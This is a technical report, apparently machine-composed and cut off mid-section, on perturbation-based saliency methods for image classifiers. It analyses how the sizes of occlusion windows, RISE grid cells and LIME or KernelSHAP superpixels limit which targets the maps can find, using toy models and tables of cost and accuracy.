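# Finding salient image regions of any size with perturbation-based explanations

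## What perturbation-based saliency maps are, and what scale means in them

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores that shows how much each part of an image contributed to one output of a model. Researchers use these maps to check what an image classifier relies on. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) gives the example of a network that labels a biopsy malignant. The label alone doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of the cells or to a smudge on the slide.

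Perturbation-based methods build a saliency map by hiding part of the image, running the model again and recording how the output changes. They need only the model's input and output, so people also call them black-box methods. The chosen size of the hidden part affects which objects the map can show.

### Hiding part of a photograph

A classifier gives a photograph of a kitchen a score of 9.0 for "fridge". To find out why, someone paints a grey square over the fridge and runs the classifier again, and the score falls to 3.5. With the square over the microwave instead, the score is 7.0, and with it over a patch of floor, the score stays at 9.0. The numbers in this example are invented, but perturbation-based methods do use this procedure.

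Call the classifier $f$, the photograph $x$ and the hidden region $Q$. The mask $m$ is the pattern that marks which pixels to keep (1) and which to replace (0). The baseline $b$ is whatever goes in place of the hidden pixels, here plain grey. Each run of the classifier on one image is a forward pass, the unit in which researchers count cost. In the notation of *The Query Channel* (2026), an information-theoretic study of masking methods, the altered image is a pixel-by-pixel mixture of photograph and baseline. The score drop, as Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, define it, is the difference between the two outputs:

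$$x_{\setminus Q} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b, \qquad \Delta(Q) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus Q}).$$

The drop is 5.5 for the fridge, 2.0 for the microwave and zero for the floor. The drop can also be negative, which means that hiding the region raised the score.

The simplest way to turn score drops into a map is to hide one region at a time and assign each drop to the pixels of its region. Other methods hide many regions at once, at random, and then work out which ones mattered. LIME fits a simple additive model to the responses, while RISE averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes perturbation methods as treating explanation as an "input-output experiment". That seems right, and as in any experiment, the result depends on the intervention.

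The baseline is part of that intervention. Common choices are zeros, the dataset average or a blurred copy of the image, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a map is meaningful only relative to such choices. A grey square is unusual in a kitchen, so the classifier may react to the square as well as to the missing fridge. Replacing a region with its own average colour seems less disruptive, but it leaves a plain white fridge door unchanged. Averaging removes only detail finer than the region, so what counts as "hidden" depends partly on the region's size.

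### Why anyone would do it this way

Gradient-based and activation-based methods need less computation than perturbation-based ones. Gradient-based methods compute how the output responds to tiny changes in every pixel, usually with a single backward pass through the network. Activation-based methods read the network's intermediate layers. Hiding every pixel in turn takes one forward pass per pixel, which is 50,176 passes for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, put the time this takes at up to several hours per image. Hiding patches of ten by ten pixels instead divides the number of passes by about a hundred, but makes the map correspondingly coarser. RISE, a well-established compromise, is still slow. On the same graphics card, Cooper and colleagues timed it at about 26 seconds per image, compared with 0.03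 seconds for Grad-CAM, which combines gradients and activations.

Perturbation-based methods are useful despite their extra computation because they don't need access to a model's internals. Gradients and activations are unavailable when the model can be reached only through someone else's interface, and they may not exist in usable form when the model is an ensemble that combines a neural network with, for example, a decision tree. Perturbation-based maps can also be more detailed than activation-based maps, which are limited to the resolution of the layer they come from. That resolution may be far coarser than the image's.

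When a model's internals are accessible, black-box maps are not necessarily better than maps that use them. On gigapixel pathology slides, Danese and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located tumours better than their own perturbation-based method did.

### Salient to the model, not to people

"Saliency" also has another meaning in computer vision. In salient object detection and gaze prediction, researchers build models that predict what people look at or notice first, and judge them by how well they agree with human viewers. A classifier's saliency map is correct if it shows the regions the classifier relies on, even if people would look elsewhere.

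Stefani and colleagues train networks only to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions, then extract saliency maps and compare them with eye-tracking recordings that weren't used in training. They contrast this with a driver-attention network that was trained directly on gaze data. Because their own classifiers were not, agreement between a map and human gaze is a finding about the classifier, but disagreement doesn't show that the map is wrong.

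Similarly, in the kitchen example, if the microwave contributes to the "fridge" score because the two tend to appear together, a faithful map should mark the microwave. "Target" therefore means the object or evidence on which the output depends. In photographs, researchers usually have to use the annotated object as a stand-in for the target, but this stand-in can be wrong, as the smudge on the biopsy slide shows.

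### Three lengths and two kinds of fixed resolution

Most of what follows turns on three lengths, all in pixels:

- $s$, the side of the target;
- $w$, the side of the hidden region;
- $L$, the side of the whole image, as the model receives it.

A fork and a fridge in one photograph have different $s$ and the same $L$. Photographing the fork from the same distance with a wider frame leaves $s$ unchanged and increases $L$. Enlarging the finished photograph multiplies both by the same factor. People call all three changes of scale, but a method needs different properties to handle each.

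A fixed-resolution method fixes either the size or the number of its regions before processing the image. The two choices are equivalent only if all images are the same size.

With a fixed number of regions, the side of each region grows with the image. For example, the occlusion setting that Danese and colleagues took from earlier work always uses a window one seventh of the image's side ($w = L/7$). Methods that cut the image into a set number of superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) behave in much the same way, though their regions are irregular.

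If the window side $w$ is fixed in pixels, the number of regions grows with the image side $L$. Non-overlapping square windows take $1 + (L/w)^2$ forward passes, one for the untouched image and one for each window, so doubling $L$ roughly quadruples the number of passes.

The table gives this calculation for a seven-by-seven grid of windows and for windows 32 pixels wide, which are the same when the image is 224 pixels wide. The last row is for an image with the side length of the largest pathology slide that Danese and colleagues used.

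| Image side $L$ | Fixed count: region side $w$ | Fixed count: forward passes | Fixed side ($w = 32$): forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 146 | 50 | 1,025 |
| 8,192 | 1,170 | 50 | 65,537 |
| 110,848 | 15,835 | 50 | about 12 million |

Suppose the target is 32 pixels wide. At $L = 224$ it can fill a window completely. At $L = 8{,}192$, with a fixed number of windows, it fills less than a thousandth of a window's area, and the map can't show where in the window the target lies. Fixing the window's side instead keeps the detail but soon requires too much computation. Even with unlimited computation, a 32-pixel window that suits a fork may hide so little of a large fridge that the score barely changes.

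### What "scale-invariant" can mean

This report examines the claim by Cooper and colleagues (journal version 2022) that their method, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), "identifies salient regions regardless of scale". HiPe is hierarchical, meaning that it tests large regions first and splits only selected ones into smaller regions. When the regions are squares that each split into four equal squares, the nested division is called a quadtree. Cooper and colleagues argue that nobody can know the size of the important features in advance, so any method that requires the user to choose a window size or mask resolution implicitly limits which features it can detect.

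"Regardless of scale" sounds like one property. It could be at least three, and a method can have one without the others.

**Finding targets of any size** means that the map marks the target whether $s$ is small or large, without anyone retuning $w$. Cooper and colleagues plainly mean this, since they contrast HiPe with methods whose settings restrict the size of the detectable region. This practical property comes in degrees. HiPe has a lower limit on target size because the smallest region it hides is four pixels on a side.

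Scores are **comparable** if a score given to a large region means the same thing as a score given to a small one, so that a user can rank them. A method can find both regions without giving them comparable scores. Suppose that hiding a cupboard of 100 by 100 pixels lowers the model's output score by 2.0, and hiding a fork of 10 by 10 pixels lowers it by 0.5. By total drop, the cupboard matters four times as much. By drop per pixel, the fork matters 25 times as much. Both rankings are valid, since total drop shows which object the output depends on most and drop per pixel shows where the evidence is densest. But a method that combines regions of several sizes in one map has to choose some rule, and that rule determines which pixel ranks highest.

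**Equivariance under resizing.** Enlarging the image simply enlarges the map. This is closest to the formal use of the term. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, point out that computer-vision researchers sometimes say "scale invariance" when they only mean that a system copes with objects of varying sizes, whereas in the stricter sense a classifier is scale-invariant if its output doesn't change when the input is rescaled. For a map the matching requirement is that it changes along with the image. If $S_a$ enlarges an image by a factor $a$ and $E(x)$ is the map for image $x$, the two requirements are

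$$f(S_a x) = f(x) \quad \text{(model)}, \qquad E(S_a x) = S_a E(x) \quad \text{(map)}.$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, examined how explanations should respond to transformations such as shifts and rotations. If shifting an image doesn't change the model's output, a faithful map should shift with the image. They could guarantee this for perturbation-based methods only under certain conditions, including that the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged. Their proofs cover finite groups of transformations that rearrange existing pixels. Resizing creates or merges pixels, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply, but the same reasoning holds up to interpolation error.

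Passing a resizing test is neither necessary nor sufficient for the property that Cooper and colleagues claim. Consider the seven-by-seven occlusion grid with a grey baseline, applied to a model whose scores do not change when the image is resized. When the image is doubled in size, the target and the windows double with it. Every window hides the same content and causes the same score drop as before, so the new map is the old one at twice the size. The method is therefore equivariant, but it can still miss the fork at both sizes. Conversely, a method that always refines down to four-pixel regions might find every target and still fail the test, because it draws a finer map of the enlarged photograph than of the original.

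### When the model is the one that fails

Requiring the method to be equivariant makes sense only if the model itself responds the same way to objects of any size, and ordinary convolutional networks don't. Jansson and Lindeberg explain that a network's fixed filter size and depth give it a preferred scale. Training on rescaled copies of the images helps somewhat, but performance degrades at object sizes that were absent from training. Their account dates from 2021 and covers one type of architecture. Current models may well handle a wider range of sizes, but it would be surprising if that range had no limits.

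A model's saliency maps can lose much of their equivariance even when the model is nearly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar found this in networks whose predictions changed only slightly when the input was rotated, reflected or shifted.

If a map leaves a small fork blank, the method may have missed a fork that the model relied on, or the model may not have used the fork, so the blank is correct. Cooper and colleagues show a photograph in which HiPe and two methods with access to the network's internals mark a fork, while RISE and another perturbation method don't. They suspect that the fork was too small for those two to detect. The agreement between three different methods is some evidence that the network used the fork, but this is only one image, which they chose to show how much maps can differ.

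Danese and colleagues handle the problem more systematically. They generate scenes in which a checkerboard square, 16 to 256 pixels wide, sits among distracting patterns on a textured background, and train small networks to report whether the checkerboard is present. They render each scene at the largest size and crop it around the centre to get smaller images, so $s$ stays fixed while $L$ runs from 256 to 8,192 pixels. They keep a scene only if, at every image size, the network answers correctly both with and without the target and the two raw scores differ by at least 1. If a map misses the checkerboard in one of these scenes, the saliency method has failed, not the network. The test is limited to scenes the network classifies correctly by this margin, and it varies the size of the image around a target rather than resizing the whole picture.

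### Four measures

Four measures are common in this literature. The Pointing Game counts a hit when the map's highest-scoring pixel lies on the annotated target. The Energy-based Pointing Game (EPG) is the share of the map's positive score that falls inside the target's bounding box. Deletion removes pixels from highest score to lowest and measures how quickly the model's output falls. Insertion starts from a blurred or blank image, restores pixels in the same order and measures how quickly the output rises.

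The Pointing Game and EPG need someone to mark the target, so they penalise a map that correctly points at the microwave. Deletion and Insertion need no annotation, but they feed the model partly erased images, a kind that may be absent from its training data. All four also have biases that depend on the target's size.

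## Occlusion with a window of one size

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the output depended most on a wheel.

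### Sliding the square

The method, now usually called occlusion, has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and note the score $f(x)$.
2. Cover the top-left corner with a square window of side $w$, run the classifier again and record the score drop.
3. Move the window $t$ pixels to the right and repeat. At the end of the row, go back to the left edge, $t$ pixels further down.
4. Write each drop into a grid at the position of the window's centre, then enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

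The step $t$ is the stride. If $Q_i$ is the window centred on position $i$, the map $E$ and the number of forward passes $N$ are

$$E_i = \Delta(Q_i), \qquad N = 1 + \left(\left\lfloor \frac{L-w}{t} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2.$$

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remained after occlusion, so low values marked the important places. Plotting the drop in probability gives the same information, with high values marking them instead.

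The window side $w$ sets how much of the image each forward pass removes, and the stride $t$ sets how closely the measurements are spaced. A small stride makes a map look detailed, but each value still describes a whole window. With $w = 64$ and $t = 1$, neighbouring windows share 98% of their pixels.

Overlapping windows allow other ways to assemble the map. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a version that adds each drop to every pixel under the window. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) uses 5×5-pixel windows at stride 1 and gives each pixel the average drop of the windows that contain it.

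### A window larger than the target

A toy model shows what the wrong window size does. Let the score be the fraction of the target that is visible, so that it is 1 for the whole target and 0 for none of it. Nothing else in the image affects the score, and neither does the baseline. Cooper and colleagues used a similar stand-in, which simply adds up pixel values, to test their own method. If $T$ is the target and vertical bars mean area in pixels, the drop is

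$$\Delta(Q) = \frac{|Q \cap T|}{s^2}.$$

If a target is 16 pixels wide and the window is 64 pixels wide, the window covers the whole target at $64 - 16 + 1 = 49$ horizontal positions and as many vertical ones. At stride 1, that makes 2,401 positions with the same drop, 1.0. The map therefore has a plateau of 49 by 49 pixels, more than nine times the area of the target, and a sloping border that brings the total width to 79 pixels.

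The drop is as large as it can be, so in that sense the method has found the target. But all the pixels on the plateau tie for the highest score. Danese and colleagues break such ties at random when they score the Pointing Game, and by that rule this map would count as a hit only about 11% of the time.

Averaging over overlapping windows removes the plateau, and in this model the highest average falls at the centre of the target. But the peak is very broad. Sixteen pixels from the centre, well outside the target, the score is still about four-fifths of its maximum, and the mark is now 142 pixels wide. With a real classifier, a second object nearby or the classifier's response to the grey square itself could easily move such a shallow peak.

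### A window smaller than the target

With the sizes swapped, the target is 64 pixels wide and the window 16. A window inside the target removes $16^2/64^2 = 1/16$ of the evidence, and the score drops by 0.0625.

In the toy model this does no harm. The drops are small but in the right place, so rescaling the colours would give a good map of the target. It becomes a problem when something else also changes the score. If the edges of the grey square shift the output by 0.1 in either direction, depending on where they fall, that shift hides the much smaller drop from the target. A 64-pixel window over the same target would produce a drop of 1.0, which would still stand out.

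It gets worse if the model doesn't need the whole target. Suppose that the score reaches its maximum once half the target is visible. If $v$ is the visible fraction, the score is now $\min(1, 2v)$. A 16-pixel window leaves 15/16 of the target in view, so the score doesn't change at all. This is true at every position, and the map is blank. For a window inside the target,

$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; 2\frac{w^2}{s^2} - 1\right),$$

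so the window has to be wider than $s/\sqrt{2}$, about 45 pixels here, before the map shows anything.

| Window side, for a 64-pixel target | Drop, additive model | Drop, model that needs half the target |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 46 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rescaling a map of zeros doesn't reveal the salient region, and neither does a smaller stride or a longer run. Occlusion always starts from the complete image and removes one window, so it can't detect evidence that the rest of the image makes redundant. Here the redundant evidence lies within one object, but it can also lie in separate places, which causes problems for hierarchical methods too.

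Some saturation comes from the choice of output. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores (logits) into probabilities, which shrinks differences between scores when the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a two-class model, a fall in the logit from 6 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.993. Danese and colleagues avoid this by measuring drops in the logit, but a network can also saturate in its earlier layers.

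The same trade-off appears outside images. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies occlusion to recordings of brain activity, using windows 50 samples long. The paper justifies this length as a compromise, because longer windows may obscure local patterns and shorter ones may barely disturb patterns spread out over time.

### What happens in real classifiers

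Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested both failures. They placed a tennis ball, either 19 or 84 pixels wide, on an empty background of 224 by 224 pixels and ran occlusion with windows of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels. For the small ball, the marked area grew with the window until it was larger than the ball. For the large ball, the maps from the three smallest windows were blank.

Saturation seems to have caused those blank maps. A 29-pixel window hides about 15% of a ball 84 pixels across, which would have produced a visible drop under the additive model. The demonstration used only two artificial images, but in the same study, even a 53-pixel window caused almost no drop on a photograph of a large white fence.

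Bansal and colleagues also measured how much maps of ordinary photographs depend on window size. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. Two were standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and two were "robust" versions, trained to resist small deliberate changes to pixels. With the stride fixed at 3, they compared the map from a 29-pixel window with the maps from the other four sizes, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. They also measured each map's error in locating the annotated object. The number after ± is the spread of that error across window sizes for a single photograph, averaged over the photographs.

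| Classifier | SSIM with the 29-pixel map | Localisation error, windows of 5 to 53 pixels | Localisation error, windows of 52 to 54 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.35 ± 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.65 | 0.33 ± 0.17 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.69 | 0.35 ± 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |

For all four classifiers, the spread in error over the wide range of window sizes was more than half the average error. Even changing the window's side by one pixel noticeably altered the error for the two standard networks. Deletion and Insertion scores also varied, by roughly a fifth to two-fifths of their averages.

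I would read the SSIM column with some caution, because SSIM can rate two nearly blank maps as very similar.

The photographs also weren't sorted by object size, so the study shows that maps depend heavily on the window, but not that a mismatch between window size and object size explains every difference. Bansal and colleagues point out that averages over a dataset hide much of this variation, because a method's mean score can look stable while the maps of individual photographs change a great deal.

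### The cost of small windows

Small windows also take a lot of computation. Even without overlap ($t = w$), their number grows with the square of $L/w$. With 8-pixel windows, an image 224 pixels wide needs 784 windows, and an image 8,192 pixels wide needs 1,048,576. Fleuret's *Visualizing the processing in the input* describes one position per pixel as the ideal, but practice has to fall short of this because the same windows would take 47,089 positions on the small image and about 67 million on the large one.

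Total computing time grows even faster than the number of forward passes. If the time for one pass is proportional to the number of pixels, each pass on the larger image takes about 1,340 times as long. There are also about 1,340 times as many passes, so the total time is about 1.8 million times as long.

The pathology classifier that Danese and colleagues explain processes a slide tile by tile, so they can speed up each occlusion pass by storing the features of each tile and recomputing only the tiles that a window partly covers. Fifty passes on one slide took 0.6 seconds. This method doesn't reduce the number of passes, and it doesn't work for a network that processes the whole image together.

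The number of passes is also the same wherever the evidence is. If a 16-pixel target is in one corner of the 8,192-pixel image, nearly all of the million passes occlude only background.

The seven-by-seven grid, by contrast, never needs more than 49 windows, but on the larger image each one is about 1,170 pixels wide. In the additive model, a window that contains the 16-pixel-wide target still produces the full drop of 1.0, so the map marks a block of about 1.37 million pixels, of which only about 1 in 5,350 lies on the target.

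### Why not try several sizes and keep the best map?

Running several window sizes doesn't have to take much more compute than running one. If the windows don't overlap, each doubling of the side length divides the number of passes by four, so all the larger sizes together add at most about a third to the passes needed for the smallest. With a fixed stride, each extra size needs nearly as many passes as the first.

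It is harder to know which map is best. The right window size depends on the size of the target, which is still unknown. Choosing the window with the largest drop doesn't work either. In both toy models, enlarging a window never reduces the drop, so this rule would always favour the largest window.

In practice, people often choose the window size by eye. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares occlusion maps for the label "tiger cat" at six window sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels, and chooses 35 as a good trade-off between sharpness and a smooth appearance. A map's appearance is not evidence about the classifier, though it is a reasonable basis for choosing an illustration. Suppose a network recognises cats partly by the sofa they lie on. Someone who expects to see a cat will prefer the window size that produces a cat-shaped mark, and may discard the map that shows the sofa. Cooper and colleagues raise the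 same worry about explanation methods that people tune until the maps look sensible. Choosing a different window size for each photograph also makes the maps harder to compare.

A numerical criterion can replace personal judgment in choosing the window size. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tests windows of 1 to 10 pixels on game-playing agents and keeps the settings with the best Insertion result among those that produce a map within three seconds. This probably suits games, where objects tend to stay the same size from frame to frame. For photographs, the size that is best on average can still be wrong for a particular image. Also, if the window is chosen by Insertion score, a good Insertion score is no longer independent evidence that the map is right.

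Object detectors are a partial exception, because they output a bounding box around each object. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) uses the box to set the patch size, with smaller patches for smaller boxes. An ordinary classifier outputs only a label and a score. Even a correct box gives only the size of the object, and the evidence might be a small part of it.

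One photograph can also contain targets as different in size as the fork and the fridge, and no single window maps both well. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) averages the drops from squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels. This removes the need to pick one size, but it still requires choosing how to weight the three.

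## Random masks and superpixels with a fixed number of regions

Occlusion misses evidence that the rest of the image makes redundant. Random masking partly avoids this by hiding about half the image in each forward pass and comparing many passes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) masks the cells of a coarse grid, while LIME and KernelSHAP mask superpixels. All three normally fix the number of regions in advance.

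### How RISE builds a map

RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, it works like this:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide), independently and with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values and gives the mask soft edges.
3. Cut a piece of 224 by 224 pixels out of it at a random position. This shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
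4. Multiply the photograph by the mask, which dims the hidden parts towards black, and record the classifier's score.
5. Repeat with new masks, then average all the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score.

If $M_i$ is the $i$th of $N$ masks, the map's value at pixel $u$ is

$$R(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(u),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M(u)]$ is the expected mask value at that pixel, here 0.5. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, if the masks contained only 0s and 1s, $R(u)$ would be the mean score over the masks that keep pixel $u$. A pixel that the classifier ignores therefore gets the average score over all masks, not zero. Only differences within a RISE map carry information, and a measure such as EPG, which adds up all positive scores, penalises the high background level.

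Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for starting from such a small grid. Switching pixels on and off independently can change a classifier's score erratically, and there are $2^{50{,}176}$ ways to do it, compared with $2^{49}$ for the grid. They chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

Hiding several cells at once lets RISE detect some redundant evidence. For the earlier classifier, which needs only half the target for its full score of 1, occlusion with a cell-sized window gives a blank map when the target covers four cells. Random masks sometimes hide three or all four of these cells, which lowers the score. The mean score is 0.9375 over the masks that keep a given target cell and 0.8125 over all masks, so the target stands out by 0.125.

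### Locating a target within a cell

Like the windows of the seven-by-seven occlusion grid, the cells are nominally $L/7$ wide, which is 32 pixels at $L = 224$ and about 1,170 pixels at $L = 8{,}192$. Without the random shifts, all the pixels in a cell would appear and disappear together and get the same score.

Suppose that the target is a single pixel, that the score is 1 when this pixel is visible and 0 otherwise, and that the cells have hard edges. If $c$ is the width of a cell, a pixel at horizontal distance $d_x$ and vertical distance $d_y$ from the target has the expected score

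$$R = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d_x}{c}\right)\left(1 - \frac{d_y}{c}\right)$$

as long as both distances are below $c$, and 1/2 otherwise. The peak is exactly on the target, wherever the target lies. In principle, then, RISE can locate a target much more finely than one cell.

In practice this takes many masks. A mask can distinguish two nearby pixels only if a cell edge falls between them and exactly one of the two cells is visible. When the cells are 32 pixels wide, this happens for two pixels three apart in a row in 4.7% of masks, or 375 in 8,000. When the cells are 1,170 pixels wide, it happens in 0.13%, or about 10 in 8,000. To get as many useful comparisons on the larger image, RISE would need about 37 times as many masks, nearly 300,000.

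Cooper and colleagues claim more generally that larger inputs need more masks, which is true if the map must resolve details of the same size in pixels. If the map only has to show which seventh of the image matters, the number of masks can stay the same, although each forward pass still takes longer. RISE took Danese and colleagues nearly 11 hours on one gigapixel pathology slide.

### Targets that cover many cells

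Large targets cause a different problem. Suppose that the target covers $k$ cells, that the grid doesn't move, and that the classifier gives a score of 1 only when all $k$ cells are visible. A random mask keeps all of them with probability $2^{-k}$, which is therefore the expected score of every background pixel. For a pixel on the target, one of the cells is already known to be visible, so the expected score is $2^{-(k-1)}$. The gap between target and background is

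$$2^{-(k-1)} - 2^{-k} = 2^{-k},$$

which halves with every cell added to the target.

| Cells covering the target, $k$ | Expected score on the target | Expected score of background | Gap | Masks out of 8,000 that show the whole target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 500 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0.000015 | 0.000015 | 0.12 |

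Rescaling the colours would make a small gap visible, but it would also magnify the noise. When the target covers nine cells, only about 16 masks contribute to the map. All 16 show the target, and each background cell appears in about half of them. But of the 40 background cells, the one that appears most often will typically be in about 12 masks, so it scores three-quarters as much as the target. When the target covers 16 cells, almost nine runs out of ten will have no mask among the 8,000 that shows the whole target, and the map will be blank.

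Few classifiers need every part of an object, so this case is extreme. If each cell contributes an equal share of the score, the gap is $1/(2k)$, which shrinks much more slowly. At the opposite extreme, where any one visible cell is enough for the full score, the gap is again $2^{-k}$ because the score almost never falls.

A finer grid increases $k$. Doubling the number of cells per side makes a target that filled one cell cover four, and in the model that needs the whole target, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.0625. A grid fine enough to outline a fork may therefore need far more masks to show the fridge.

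### Noise, and objects of different sizes

Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, "especially in presence of objects with varying sizes", and attribute this to the limited number of masks. In some of the failures they show, the maps highlight the more important features but also parts of the background.

Some of this noise arises because RISE normalises the map by how often a pixel should be visible, rather than how often it actually was. Over 8,000 masks, the actual count typically differs from the expected 4,000 by about 45, or 1.1%. If the average score is 0.5, this alone shifts a pixel's value by about 0.0056. If a fork fits in one cell and adds 0.01 to the score whenever it is visible, its pixels should stand out by 0.005, which is less than the noise. A fridge that also fits in one cell but adds 0.4 would still be obvious.

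Dividing by the actual count would remove this error, but RISE's measurement of the fork would still be noisy because the fridge goes in and out of view.

Petsiuk and colleagues also argue that RISE is less sensitive to object size than an earlier image-captioning method that probes with patches of one fixed size. This seems fair, since RISE often hides neighbouring cells together, forming larger areas, but the smallest area it hides is still about one cell.

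### Does a finer grid help?

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested whether a coarse grid was one reason RISE had performed poorly on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with defects. The table gives the Deletion scores of four networks for three grids. Lower scores are better, and a score close to 1 means the network's output hardly fell as pixels disappeared.

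| Grid | ResNet18 with attention | Swin-Tiny | DenseNet121 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 cells | 0.886 | 0.709 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| 16 × 16 cells | 0.893 | 0.855 | 0.960 | 0.989 |
| 32 × 32 cells | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.914 |

Going from 8 to 16 cells per side made the score worse for all four networks, and only one network did better with 32 cells than with 8. The paper concludes that the coarse grid alone doesn't explain the poor results. But it didn't vary the number of masks, and a finer grid needs more of them. The extra noise may have cancelled out the gain in resolution, but the results don't show whether it did. The test also used 200 images for the 8-cell grid and only 50 for each of the others, so small differences between that grid and the other two mean little.

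### LIME and KernelSHAP on superpixels

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) first divides the image into $K$ superpixels. It then hides random combinations of them, runs the classifier on each altered image and fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the scores. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), the surrogate is typically a ridge regression, a linear regression that discourages large coefficients. If $z_{ij}$ is 1 when superpixel $j$ is visible in image $i$ and 0 when it is hidden, LIME chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

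$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \left( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \beta_j z_{ij} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} \beta_j^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the altered image, $\pi_i$ is a weight that is larger for images closer to the original, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the fit discourages large coefficients. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much the score rises when superpixel $j$ becomes visible, averaged over the states of the others. LIME paints every pixel of the superpixel with this value. The constant $\beta_0$ absorbs the background level that RISE leaves in its maps.

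KernelSHAP also fits a weighted linear model, but with different weights. Sarpong and Commey note that with suitable weights, the regression gives the same values as the Shapley formula from game theory. The Shapley value of a superpixel is its average effect on the score when superpixels become visible one at a time, in random order.

The choice of weights matters for large targets. For the earlier classifier that needs all $k$ regions of its target, equal weights and no penalty give each target region an expected coefficient of $2^{-(k-1)}$, which is 0.004 for nine regions. The Shapley value is $1/k$, or 0.11, because each of the nine regions is equally likely to be the last one needed in a random order. KernelSHAP obtains this value by giving the most weight to images that are almost complete or almost empty, where a single region is most likely to make a difference. LIME gives more weight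 only to the almost complete images, which helps when the classifier needs the whole target but not when any part of it is enough.

None of these weightings makes the regions smaller. With 50 superpixels, the average region in a 224-pixel image covers about 1,000 pixels, the area of a square 32 pixels wide. At $L = 8{,}192$, it covers 1.34 million pixels, the area of a square about 1,160 pixels wide. The resolution is practically the same as that of RISE's grid, but the superpixel boundaries stay the same in every altered image. More samples therefore give a more accurate coefficient for each superpixel but can't show where in the superpixel the evidence lies. A target 16 pixels wide takes up about a quarter of an average superpixel in the small image and about 1/5,200 of one in the large image.

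Using more superpixels would fix this, but the regression would then have more coefficients to estimate. At $L = 8{,}192$, there would be 65,536 regions the size of 32-pixel squares, while the LIME code that Petsiuk and colleagues ran uses 1,000 samples. Danese and colleagues therefore list KernelSHAP's computation as growing with $L^2$ if the regions keep their size in pixels.

### Segments that follow contours

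Superpixels follow the edges in an image, so one may coincide with the target. Hiding that superpixel removes all of the evidence and nothing else, and the map has a sharp outline in the right place. A regular grid may split a 32-pixel target between four cells, even though the target would fit in one.

This works only if the target has a visible edge. A faint lesion may share a superpixel with healthy tissue of the same colour, and an object with a strong pattern may be split across several. Image edges also may not match the regions the classifier uses. If the classifier recognises a dog by its eyes and nose, a superpixel that covers the whole head is too large.

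The shape of a hidden region can also affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon. By the same reasoning, covering a fork with a fork-shaped patch of grey may leave enough of an outline for the classifier to recognise it. The score then falls less than it should, and this error could grow as the superpixel fits the object more closely.

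Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker results to superpixels. On ResNet-50, LIME scored 0.122 on Deletion and 0.694 on Insertion, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE. But RISE used eight times as many forward passes, and the two methods calculate their maps differently, so the regions may not explain the whole difference.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *Less is More* because they change only the regions. Their method, LIMA, ranks regions by importance. They ran it with 49 superpixels from the SLICO algorithm and with regions from Segment Anything, a model that outlines whole objects and their parts. The table gives the results for three networks that match images with text, on 5,000 correctly classified photographs per network.

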